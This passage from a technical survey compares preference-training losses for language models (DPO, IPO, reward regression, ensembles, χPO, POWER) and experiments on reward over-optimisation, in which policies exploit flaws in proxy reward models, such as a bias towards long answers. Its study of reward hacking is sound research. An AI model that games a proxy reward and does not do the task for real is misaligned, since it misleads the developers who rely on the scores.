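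*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a formal reason to control for how far training moves the policy, measured by KL divergence. If the proxy's errors all lie in a range of width M, training cannot change the average error by more than M · √(KL/2). But two policies that move the same distance can do different amounts of harm, because one may move towards an overrated response and the other away from it.

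The table adjusts β so that regression moves as far as the fixed target.

| Proxy score for C | Loss | β | A | B | C | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Regression | 1 | 23.1% | 14.0% | 62.9% | 0.193 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Regression | 1.22 | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.7% | 0.133 | 0.34 |
| 1.05 | Regression | 1 | 37.6% | 22.8% | 39.6% | 0.027 | 0.49 |
| 1.05 | Regression | 0.38 | 41.5% | 11.3% | 47.2% | 0.133 | 0.47 |
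| 2 or 1.05 | Fixed target | 1 | 28.9% | 14.8% | 56.3% | 0.133 | 0.36 |

The fixed target still does better when C scores 2, but its lead shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02, so more than half of the lead came from moving less. When C scores 1.05, regression keeps most of its advantage even though it moves five times as far as before.

For small moves, a simple formula explains both results. The change in true reward is approximately

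ρ · s · √(2 · KL),

where s is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy and ρ is the correlation between the true reward and the scores that the loss fits. The correlation is −0.65 for regression when C scores 2, −0.08 when C scores 1.05, and −0.50 for the fixed target. So at a given distance, the size of the targets no longer matters, only their pattern.

A fixed target spaces the three responses evenly. If C scores 1.5, the proxy's scores are also evenly spaced, and the two losses produce the same policies as β varies. At equal distance, the fixed target is better when C scores above 1.5, and regression is better when C scores between 1 and 1.5.

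The example favors the fixed target in one respect, because the true rewards are evenly spaced too. With a perfect proxy, the two methods would tie at every KL distance. If the true rewards were unevenly spaced, regression on a perfect proxy would win, since its optimum has the highest reward any policy can reach at that KL distance.

The protection also depends on how the proxy produces its labels. If we draw many labels from the proxy's Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the higher score (hard labels), IPO recovers the size of the gaps from how often each response wins. When C scores 2, IPO's true reward at a distance of 0.133 is then 0.34, the same as for regression. Hard labels discard the size of the gaps, which protects against large errors but also makes them do badly on near-ties.

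### Combining several reward models

Fixed and dynamic targets both use the proxy as given. Other remedies change the proxy or limit how much the policy can rely on it. Three sources of error matter here. Annotators sometimes label the worse response as better. A reward model can learn a false rule even from good labels, such as that longer responses are better. Coverage can also be thin, so that the data contain little or no evidence about some responses.

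Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, each with a different random starting point and order of examples. They combined the scores for each response by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are conservative, because a response gets a high combined score only if the individual models' scores are consistently high.

The combined score is still one number per response, so Theorem 1 still applies when it is used as the regression target. In the three-response example, suppose the first model scores C at 2, the second scores it correctly at 0, and both score A and B correctly. Regression with β = 1 then gives the following results.

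| Score used for C | Value | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed model alone | 2 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0.66 |

Taking the lowest score does best because the flawed model overrates C. If that model instead scored C correctly and underrated A at 0, taking the lowest score would give a true reward of 0.50, and taking the mean would give 0.58. Taking the lowest score also requires a common zero for all the models, because comparisons determine each model's rewards only up to an additive constant.

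Coste and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and PPO, not regression, on a policy of 1.4 billion parameters. With a quarter of the labels flipped, best-of-n still over-optimised the mean score but not the two conservative scores. With PPO, the conservative scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

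Ensembles work best against errors that differ between models, such as those caused by random initialisation or sparse training data, and cannot detect errors that all the models share. Five models trained on labels that favour long answers will probably all favour long answers, and their agreement will look like a sign that they are reliable. *PIRA* (2025), a later paper on reward models, describes the robustness of ensembles as partial.

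### Pessimistic distillation

Fisch and colleagues apply the same caution to a whole policy instead of one response at a time. They choose a set S of plausible reward models and maximise, over policies,

the lowest value, over all r in S, of [average r under π − average r under π_ref − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

The policy must therefore improve on the reference even according to the reward model that rates the improvement lowest. Subtracting the reference policy's reward removes any constant offset between the models. If the set S is too small, it may contain no accurate model, and if it is too large, every change will score worse than the reference under at least one model and the policy will stay at the reference.

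The added forward-KL term comes from solving this problem for one reward at a time. For a given r, the highest possible average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z. Subtracting the reference policy's average reward leaves

β log Z − average r under π_ref = β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).

This is a forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained policy's. The most pessimistic reward allows the smallest improvement, so its optimal policy is the closest to the reference in forward KL (Theorem 2).

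The argument requires S to include every weighted average of its members. Fisch and colleagues state the theorem for a finite list, where it can fail. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. One reward model scores the first response higher by 1, and the other scores the second higher by 1. The best pessimistic policy is the reference itself, with a value of 0. The optimal policy for either model alone has a worst-case value of −0.34.

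In the three-response example, suppose S contains the flawed model (C scores 2), the accurate model (C scores 0) and all weighted averages of the two. The best policy leaves C's probability at exactly one third, because the models score C differently, and shifts probability from B to A, because every model in S scores A above B. This policy's true reward is 0.54, which is higher than the reference policy's.

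Fisch and colleagues train with a simpler loss:

lowest regression loss over the models in S + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This loss follows whichever reward model currently fits the policy best. In the example, with a small γ, it would follow the accurate model and reach a true reward of about 0.66, but only because matching that model requires a smaller change to the policy. If matching the accurate model required the larger change, the loss would follow the flawed one.

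The set of models addresses errors in the reward model as long as its members make different errors. Fisch and colleagues trained their models on data subsets with different proportions of long preferred answers, and reported no gain from combining checkpoints from a single training run.

The forward-KL term addresses thin coverage by penalising the policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy produces. In the previous section, a dataset with only A and B left the probability of C undetermined. Among policies with zero regression loss, the one with the lowest forward KL gives C exactly its reference probability. The term works even with a single reward model. Fisch and colleagues show that in this case it amounts to pessimism over all rewards whose gaps are close to that model's on the training pairs.

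### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for thinly covered responses. The key quantity, C(π), is a milder version of the coverage coefficient from the previous section. It is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the trained policy's responses, instead of the largest value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

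average proxy error under π ≤ √(C(π) · mean squared proxy error under π_ref).

If C(π) is small, a reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses is therefore also accurate, on average, on the new policy's responses. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalising it directly limits this source of error.

KL divergence barely reflects the same danger. Suppose the reference policy produces a response one time in a million and the new policy produces it 10% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 1.06 nats, but C(π) is about 10,000.

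Huang and colleagues use both penalties together in a method called χPO. It replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and clips the resulting margin. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly 1 + R/β at most, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 22,000. The same substitution would work in reward-difference regression, because the reward gap is still a difference between two terms that depend only on z.

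In the original three-response example with C at 2, the mixed penalty helps only by keeping the policy closer to the reference. It raises the true reward to 0.41, but plain regression also reaches 0.41 at the same distance from the reference, because the uniform reference covers all three responses equally well.

The result changes if C is rare. Suppose the reference gives C a probability of 1% and splits the rest evenly between A and B, and the proxy scores C at 6.

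| Penalty | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0.743 |
| KL, β = 1 | 21.7% | 13.2% | 65.1% | 0.283 |
| KL, β = 3.3 | 51.3% | 44.1% | 4.6% | 0.733 |
| χ² and KL, β = 1 | 53.7% | 41.6% | 4.6% | 0.746 |

With KL alone, β has to rise to 3.3 to keep C below 5%, and the policy then learns little about A and B. With the mixed penalty, C stays at the same level but the policy learns more from the correct part of the proxy, so it does slightly better than the reference. The mixed penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the proxy, and C is still more than four times as likely as before.

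Huang and colleagues prove that, with β tuned to a comparison policy π*, χPO falls short of π* by at most order √(C(π*)/n) for n labelled pairs. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, even if π* is well covered. The χPO result assumes Bradley–Terry labels, pairs sampled from the reference policy and a network that can represent the optimum. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β cannot be determined from the data.

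Huang and colleagues also criticise a simpler approach to pessimism, which adds to DPO a term that keeps the reference policy's responses likely. They cite Fisch and colleagues among its proponents. The approach's coverage guarantees require a convex class of policies, which language models do not form, and they prove that it can fail without one.

The requirement that pairs come from the reference policy seems to matter in practice. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) reports how often a judge preferred the answers of trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length. On two existing datasets, whose responses came from other models, χPO scored 11.1% and 13.2%, well below DPO's 18.5% and 22.5%. When the pairs were sampled from the initial model, χPO scored 42.1% and 44.3%, slightly above DPO's 40.9% and 44.2%. These results fit the theory,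 but the two setups also started from different models.

### One stray label on a rare response

Rashidinejad and Tian also built small bandit problems (choices among a few options with unknown rewards) to show how thin coverage and a bad label combine. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have 0. The reference policy is uniform. Almost all of the N comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and on average only one is between responses 1 and 3.

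Response 3 appears exactly once with a probability of at least 37%, and when it does, the annotator prefers it to response 1 with a probability of 27%. So in at least one dataset in ten, the only evidence about response 3 is a single misleading label. A larger N does not help, because response 3 still appears only about once.

The policy gives each response a score θ between 0 and 1 and a probability proportional to e^θ. To isolate the problem, Rashidinejad and Tian assume that responses 1 and 2 already have their best scores, 1 and 0. The part of the IPO loss that involves response 3 is then

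(θ₃ − 1 − 1/(2τ))².

For any τ, this decreases until θ₃ = 1. The final policy gives responses 1 and 3 the same probability, 42%, and its average reward is 0.42, which is better than the reference's 0.33 but below the best possible 0.58. DPO ends at the same policy. A fixed target does not help because it is just as large for a pair with one label as for a pair with thousands.

Rashidinejad and Tian did not analyse regression, but it would also go wrong on the same data if the reward model had a separate score for each response. The reward model could detect the wrong label only from other evidence, such as similar responses elsewhere in the dataset.

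Their remedy, POWER, optimises the policy against an unfavourable reward. For each policy, it considers the reward r that minimises

Bradley–Terry loss of r + η · [average r under π − average r under a baseline policy + β · weighted entropy of π],

and it then chooses the policy that makes this minimum as high as possible. If the labels say little about a response, a low reward for it costs almost nothing in the first term, so the policy gains little by relying on that response. The weighted entropy favours spread-out policies and replaces the KL penalty. With weights of 1/length and the preferred responses as the baseline, the problem reduces to a DPO-like loss on length-normalised log-probabilities, without a reference policy, plus η times a loss that rewards copying preferred responses.

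The copying term solves the bandit problem. Response 3 is preferred in only one of the N comparisons, so the term favours responses 1 and 2, which lose probability when response 3 gains it. POWER finds the best policy if η exceeds (2 + e)/(N − 2 − e), which is about 0.05 for N = 100. More generally, POWER's shortfall relative to any policy that the data cover well shrinks as 1/√N. POWER therefore addresses thin coverage and the harm that bad labels can do where coverage is thin, but not a bias shared by all the labels.

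### When caution does harm

In Rashidinejad and Tian's other bandit problem, Response 3 is now the only good one, and the initial policy already favours it, with an average reward of 0.58. Response 3 again appears in one comparison, but this time the annotator wrongly rejects it. POWER lowers Response 3's score to 0 and ends at the uniform policy, with a reward of 0.33. IPO with τ = 1 ends at 0.45, because its target is a limited change from the initial policy. Rashidinejad and Tian add labels that change during training to address this case.

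Conservative offline training can also cause problems in later online training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied policies trained first offline with a KL-style penalty and then online against an ensemble of learned reward models. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, it found that a larger offline β led to more damage from reward hacking in the online stage. The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes the policy's responses less varied and concentrates them where the reward models had little training data.

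## What do experiments with a known true reward show?

The previous section's examples used true rewards that we could write down. With real language models, researchers choose a standard to serve as the true reward, train policies, and score them by that standard. Four studies have done this for the losses in this reference. Three, from 2024, used small models, and the fourth, from 2025, used models with up to 70 billion parameters.

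| Study | Stand-in for the true reward | Policies | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4's choice between the policy's summary and the dataset's | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | DPO, IPO, SLiC |
| Fisch and colleagues | an "oracle" reward model | PaLM 2-XS | DPO, IPO, regression, pessimistic versions |
| Sun and colleagues | a reward model of 340 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | DPO, regression, RPO, SimPO, KTO |
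| Gao and colleagues (REBEL) | GPT-4's choice, and chat benchmarks | Pythia, 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters; Llama 3 8B | regression, DPO, PPO |

A clean test of the target would train policies on the same pairs, with the same information about quality, and compare them at the same KL distance from the reference. Experiments rarely meet these conditions. They often pair a new loss with freshly sampled responses, a reward model that adds information to the labels, or an extra setting to tune. The new loss may also just move the policy further from the reference.

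### A fixed target delays the decline

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on TL;DR, a dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is max(0, 1 − βh). For each loss and model size, they tried seven values of β and saved four checkpoints during one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

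With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost at once. Even at 6.9 billion parameters, most runs with a small β peaked within the first quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL distance kept growing. That quarter is only about 180 training steps, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 150.

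IPO declined less than the other two losses, and its 6.9-billion-parameter models showed little or no decline, but its smallest models did decline. A fixed target therefore seems to help without preventing over-optimisation. One reason is that the target is fixed for βh, so the target for h grows as β shrinks. With β = 0.01, the target is h = 100, which in a short run hardly differs from DPO's infinite target.

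IPO also ended at a lower KL distance than DPO for the same β. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because IPO stops at βh = 1, where the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to h is still 54% of its initial size. Raising β could limit DPO in a similar way. The flat curve at 6.9 billion parameters may therefore mean that IPO's win rate holds up better at large KL distances, or that its runs did not go far enough for the win rate to decline. With 256 posts, each win rate also has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which could hide a small drop.

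SLiC performed much like DPO, even though, like IPO, it stops pushing the margin up at βh = 1. Above that point, SLiC leaves the margin alone, whereas IPO pulls it back. Training on one pair also changes the margins of similar pairs, so many margins can overshoot. The pull back towards the target may therefore matter more than having a finite target, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

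Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted the formula d(a − b·log d) to reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The formula also fitted these win rates, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as their formula, so the data support the finding that win rates rise and then fall more than they support any particular formula.

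Without an outside judge, a developer would have struggled to know when to stop training. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was related to the win rate. The probability of the preferred responses was not a simple warning sign either, because as it fell, win rates first improved and later declined.

Preference training tends to exaggerate any preference for long answers in the data, so Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Correcting this known flaw in the implicit reward changed the curve, but the model still over-optimised, perhaps even more than before.

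They also built a toy problem small enough to track every possible output. A recurrent network made three successive choices from three options, giving 27 possible sequences. It was trained on three demonstrations, then on one preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved much of the probability to sequences that were not in the data, and the probability of the preferred sequence could fall sharply with any of the three. The results were noisy but consistent with the earlier argument that a finite margin between two responses does not control the probability of a third.

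### Fixed and dynamic targets on biased data

Only Fisch and colleagues compared IPO directly with regression. They trained an oracle reward model on human judgments of TL;DR summaries and then used it to relabel every pair, so the oracle's score was the true reward by construction. After relabelling, the longer summary won in 61% of the pairs. (A summary counted as longer if it had at least 10% more tokens.)

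From these pairs, they selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each. The longer summary won 20% of the time in the first set, 30% in the second, and so on up to 80%. Every label agreed with the oracle, so the bias came only from the selection of pairs. A model trained on the first set can easily learn that short summaries are better, although the oracle tends to prefer long ones.

Fisch and colleagues trained the reward model for regression on the same 30,000 pairs as DPO and IPO, so plain regression had no extra data. They also tuned the methods fairly evenly, trying seven values of β for DPO and regression and seven values of τ for IPO. They chose the settings and the checkpoint on validation data, then measured how far each policy's average oracle reward exceeded the initial policy's.

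Every method improved on the initial policy at every level of bias. When the longer summary won at most half the time, plain regression, regression with a forward-KL penalty, and the ensemble version all beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble was generally the best. When the longer summary won 70% or 80% of the time, plain regression did best and again significantly beat DPO and IPO. The paper claims no such advantage at 60%, the level closest to the natural rate of 61%.

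This is the strongest evidence for dynamic targets in the four studies. IPO and plain regression both use a squared error and had the same pairs, so neither the shape of the loss nor the choice of responses can explain the difference. Random labelling errors cannot explain it either, because there were none. That leaves three possible causes:

- Regression sets smaller targets for near-ties.
- A separately trained reward model may generalise better than the policy's implicit reward.
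- The policies may have ended at different KL distances.

One result counts against the explanation that regression does better only because it keeps the policy closer to the reference. Fisch and colleagues also added the forward-KL penalty, which limits movement away from the reference, to DPO. If the explanation were right, this version of DPO should have closed much of the gap, but it brought no benefit compared with regression. The check is only partial, because they used one schedule for the strength of the penalty and did not match how far the policies moved from the reference.

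The best setting for restraint, β in the DPO-based methods and τ in IPO, was also smaller when the longer summary won more often. This fits the theory, because a developer can safely follow the data further when the data agree with the true reward.

The ensemble succeeded because its five reward models were trained on subsets with different length biases. The longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the subset. When the policy's data favoured short summaries, the loss mostly relied on reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones.

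The form of the loss suggests why. It uses the reward model that currently fits the policy best. At the start of training h = 0, so this is the model with the smallest reward gaps. If the better summary is also the shorter one, a reward model biased towards length gives the pair a small gap, because the bias offsets the difference in quality. The loss therefore sets small targets on the pairs where a preference for short summaries could be most harmful. Fisch and colleagues applied the rule to small batches of pairs, but the same reasoning holds when the better summary is the shorter one in most of a batch's pairs.

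The ensemble had an advantage over DPO and IPO because Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and built the subsets around it. A developer who does not know which feature is misleading would find it harder to build such an ensemble. The ensemble worked even with little data. If the longer summary wins in only 20% of 30,000 pairs, a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can contain at most 7,500 pairs.

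On data without a deliberate bias, the differences nearly disappeared. Fisch and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Against the initial policy, the ensemble won 65.8% of comparisons, plain regression 65.6% and DPO 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while plain regression won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. They did not run IPO on this dataset.

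The experiment tests robustness to biased data more than over-optimisation in the strict sense. It compares each method at its best setting and does not show how quickly the true reward falls when training continues past that point. The error bars cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, which Fisch and colleagues checked only in pilot studies.

### Regression with the exact reward

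Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA ran experiments in which regression could use the true reward. They treated the scores from Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, as the true reward. The initial Llama 3 policy generated several answers to each of 120,000 prompts from real users, and the reward model scored the answers. Each training pair contained the highest-scoring answer and one of the others, chosen at random.

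The table shows the results of training on these stored pairs. It includes RPO, which uses the same targets as regression but measures distance with the Bernoulli KL divergence. SimPO, which needs no reference policy, and KTO are other preference losses. Win rates are against the initial policy, on test prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

| Loss | Uses the size of the gap | Reward, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Reward, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
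|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | | 5.284 | 50% | 5.469 | 50% |
| DPO | no | 5.503 | 70.5% | 5.805 | 81.7% |
| SimPO | no | 5.533 | 71.6% | 5.794 | 79.6% |
| KTO | no | 5.453 | 65.8% | 5.657 | 68.9% |
| RPO | yes | 5.496 | 69.1% | 5.774 | 78.7% |
| Regression | yes | 5.448 | 63.3% | 5.710 | 72.1% |

Regression was trained on the exact reward gaps but did worse than DPO, which used only the order of the answers. Its gain in reward was about three quarters of DPO's at both model sizes. Using four answers per prompt instead of two made no significant difference. The 8-billion-parameter results are averages over three runs, and the difference between DPO and regression is well outside their error bars. Each 70-billion-parameter result, however, comes from a single run.

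The squared error seems to be a larger part of the problem than the targets, because RPO used the same gaps and nearly matched DPO. Pairs with very large gaps can dominate a squared error. But RPO's score is not clear evidence for dynamic targets, because its tuning range included reward scales at which its loss is almost the same as DPO's.

This result is compatible with Theorem 1, under which regression on an exact reward is optimal. The theorem concerns the reward minus a KL penalty, while this test counts only the reward. With a perfect judge, moving further from the reference policy carries little risk, and DPO's infinite target may have moved the policy further. The table therefore shows how much reward each loss can obtain from accurate data, but not which loss is safest with a flawed proxy.

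This may also be why the study's result differs from that of Fisch and colleagues, who found that regression beat DPO. They used deliberately biased data and trained on about 160,000 examples drawn from 30,000 pairs, so they used each pair about five times. Sun and colleagues made one pass over pairs sampled from the initial policy. Repeated passes give DPO more time to enlarge the margin on each label, so its infinite target should do the most harm there. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is still a guess.

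Sun and colleagues include IPO in their framework but did not train a model with it, so their table compares dynamic targets with infinite ones and has no results for IPO's fixed target.

### Regression on a learned reward

In practice, the true judge is usually a group of people who cannot score every new answer. To imitate this, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on only the judged pairs and used them for online training, in which the current policy generates four new answers per prompt. They also ran the same training with the true judge.

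| Training | Win rate, 8B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, true judge, new answers | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| RPO, true judge, new answers | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Regression, learned reward, new answers | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| RPO, learned reward, new answers | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| DPO, stored pairs | 70.5% | 81.7% |

With the true judge, fresh answers helped both losses. At 8 billion parameters, regression with four answers per prompt rose from 60.1% on stored data to 77.9% on fresh answers, even though the same judge supplied the targets in both cases. That increase is larger than any difference between losses in the previous table, so when a study changes both the loss and the source of the answers, it is easy to attribute the gain to the wrong change.

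With the learned reward, regression kept only 15% of its gain in true reward at 8 billion parameters and 5% at 70 billion. The learned reward kept rising during training while the true reward fell, so regression's finite targets did not prevent reward over-optimisation.

These figures probably make the learned reward look better than it is. Sun and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by the true judge's score on validation prompts, so they could stop near that score's peak. A developer with only the learned reward would have seen it rising and kept training. The runs were also short, at no more than 250 steps, or 13% of the prompts.

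DPO on the stored pairs did much better than either online method with a learned reward, although all three depended on the same judged pairs. The experiments did not test regression on the stored pairs with the learned reward, which Fisch and colleagues did with good results, so they don't show that dynamic targets fail whenever the reward is learned. The reward model had little training data on answers like the new ones the policy generated, so the source of the answers may have hurt the results more than the target did.

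The larger policy's poorer result also does not show that larger models exploit a learned reward more, because the reward models differed in training loss as well as size. The 8-billion-parameter reward model used the Bradley–Terry loss, and the 70-billion-parameter one used a regression objective.

### Fresh answers from the same reward model

The REBEL experiments separate the effect of fresh sampling from that of the loss more cleanly. Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR with a learned reward model of the same size as the policy, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones on 600 test examples. Like REBEL, their iterative DPO baseline samples new answers and scores them with the reward model, but it keeps only the order of the two scores and applies the DPO loss.

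| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | Proxy reward, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | Proxy reward, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 24.9% | −0.51 | | 28.2% | −0.38 | |
| DPO on stored pairs | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

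At 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL beat DPO trained on stored pairs by 16.5 percentage points. Iterative DPO, which has no dynamic target, closed 9.4 points of that gap by using fresh answers, labels from the reward model and different prompts. REBEL beat iterative DPO by the remaining 7.1 points. At 1.4 billion parameters, iterative DPO beat DPO trained on stored pairs by 4.5 points, and REBEL beat iterative DPO by 7.9 points.

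KL distance probably explains only a small part of REBEL's lead over iterative DPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, REBEL moved 0.9 nats further from the initial policy than iterative DPO did. Iterative DPO's win rate rose by an average of about 1.2 points per nat, so at that rate the extra distance would account for about 1.1 points of the lead. The same calculation at 1.4 billion parameters accounts for 2.2 of the 7.9 points. Both figures are probably overestimates, because gains usually shrink as the distance grows. The results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of about 1.4 points.

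This is the closest any of the four studies comes to comparing targets at equal KL, and it favours the dynamic target. However, the alternative was DPO's infinite target, and the two losses also measure distance differently. An online version of IPO, trained on the same scored answers, would have shown whether REBEL gained from the sizes of the gaps or just from having a finite target. PPO, which also uses the size of the rewards, beat iterative DPO too, at a slightly lower KL distance. This suggests that the sizes helped REBEL, but PPO differs from DPO in too many other ways to be sure.

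The reward model's score, used as a proxy reward, was a poor guide to quality. At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO on stored pairs scored slightly higher than PPO on the proxy reward, but its win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 13.7 points lower and its KL distance was more than twice as large. GPT-4's verdicts are only a substitute for human judgment, so they are a weaker check than an oracle that defines the true reward.

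At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL reached 78.1%, PPO reached 77.6%, and RLOO reached 77.9% with four answers per prompt and 74.2% with two. Like REBEL, RLOO uses the size of the rewards, and Gao and colleagues credit REBEL's better performance to its regression update. In their approximate analysis, this update adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. The scores cannot confirm this explanation, because the PPO and RLOO figures come from other research groups, whose training setups may have differed.

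Gao and colleagues made a second controlled comparison with Llama 3 8B. The initial policy gave five answers to each prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and REBEL and DPO trained on the same pairs of best and worst answers. After one round, REBEL scored 34.5 on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 34.0. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rates were 41.8% for REBEL and 41.6% for DPO. After a correction for length, they were 48.3% and 44.9%, which suggests that REBEL won about as often with shorter answers.

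The dynamic target made little difference here, perhaps partly because each pair consisted of the best and worst of five answers. Such pairs are rarely near-ties, which are where a dynamic target should help most. A dataset with more near-ties would be a harder test for DPO and IPO.

### More rounds with a true or a learned reward

REBEL's later rounds on Llama 3 show how hard it is to recognise over-optimisation without a known true reward. After the first round, the Arena-Hard score fell, as an earlier section reported, while the AlpacaEval scores rose above their first-round level:

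| Round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 22.3 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 8.10 |
| 1 | 34.5 | 41.8% | 48.3% | 8.13 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 48.5% | 50.0% | 8.07 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 48.1% | 49.7% | 8.01 |

In the second round, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 6.7 points, but by only 1.7 after correcting for length. This suggests that the answers became longer, which would fit a reward model that overrates length. It would also fit the overfitting that Gao and colleagues suspect.

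Sun and colleagues ran three rounds with the true judge as the reward, so the policy could not over-optimise a faulty proxy. The true reward rose in every round. With RPO on stored answers at 70 billion parameters, the win rate over the initial policy was 75.9%, 85.2% and 90.3% after the three rounds. With DPO at 8 billion parameters, it was 68.0%, 76.1% and 83.0%. Repeated rounds are therefore not harmful in themselves, and they can work with either a dynamic or an infinite target when the reward is correct.

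The learned reward may not explain REBEL's decline, because the two studies also differ in their prompts and in how they measured success. Sun and colleagues used 100,000 new prompts in the second round and a mixture of new and old ones in the third, which guards against overfitting. They measured success with the same judge that had supplied the rewards, whereas Gao and colleagues used outside benchmarks.

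Benchmark scores can fail to reflect progress as well as decline. In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues found that the true judge's reward rose clearly during training, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show a trend. The drop in REBEL's MT-Bench score from 8.13 to 8.01 over three rounds is therefore weak evidence of harm. Its Arena-Hard score fell more, but identifying the cause would require a known true reward.

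### The missing comparison at equal KL

None of these four studies compares fixed and dynamic targets at equal KL distance. The table shows what the most relevant comparisons hold constant.

| Comparison | Same pairs | Same source of information | Same measure of distance | Same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO and DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Regression and IPO, Fisch and colleagues | yes | yes, through a reward model for regression | yes | not matched |
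| Regression and DPO, Sun and colleagues | yes | yes, but DPO uses only the order | no | not matched |
| REBEL and iterative DPO, Gao and colleagues | no, each policy generates its own | yes, but DPO uses only the order | no | within 1 nat at 2.8B |

The larger 2026 study by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias does not fill this gap, because it did not use preference losses.

Fisch and colleagues already ran the kind of experiment the missing test needs. They trained IPO at seven values of τ and regression at seven values of β on the same pairs, and scored the results with an oracle. Plotting the oracle reward of all those runs against their KL distance, including later checkpoints, would show whether regression still beats IPO at equal distance and which method's reward falls faster after the peak. Scoring both methods' runs with a second reward model trained on the same labels would show how the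 proxy and true rewards diverge under each target.

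## Do other ways of varying the margin help?

Since 2024, researchers have proposed many losses that vary the margin between pairs without regressing on a reward gap. Most of them subtract an offset δ inside DPO's loss:

−log σ(βh − δ).

Training continues to push the margin past δ, even though papers often call δ a target margin. The slope of the loss with respect to βh is −σ(δ − βh), which is negative at every finite margin, so on a pair with one label the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The offset only changes how large the margin gets before the pair's gradient becomes small. At βh = 3, the size of the slope is 0.05 with no offset and 0.5 with an offset of 3.

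When annotators disagree, the offset also changes the margin that training converges to. If 80% of the labels on a pair favour y1, DPO's loss is lowest at βh = 1.39. Subtracting an offset of 1 from the margin in favour of whichever response the label prefers moves that minimum to 2.15, so a positive offset leads to more optimisation.

### A fixed offset

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use one offset for every pair. Their loss also drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the length of the response. Write a(y) for log π(y|x) divided by the number of tokens in y. The SimPO loss for a pair with y1 preferred is

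−log σ(β · [a(y1) − a(y2)] − δ).

Here β is only a scaling factor because there is no KL penalty. With β = 2 and δ = 1, both within the ranges Meng and colleagues recommend, a pair's influence drops to half its maximum when a(y1) exceeds a(y2) by 0.5. At that point, the tokens of the preferred response are, on average, about 1.65 times as probable under the policy as those of the rejected one.

As Meng and colleagues increased the offset, the policy ranked more preference pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. This looks like over-optimisation, with the offset as the measure of how hard the policy is optimised, although the win rate came from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments and not from a known true reward.

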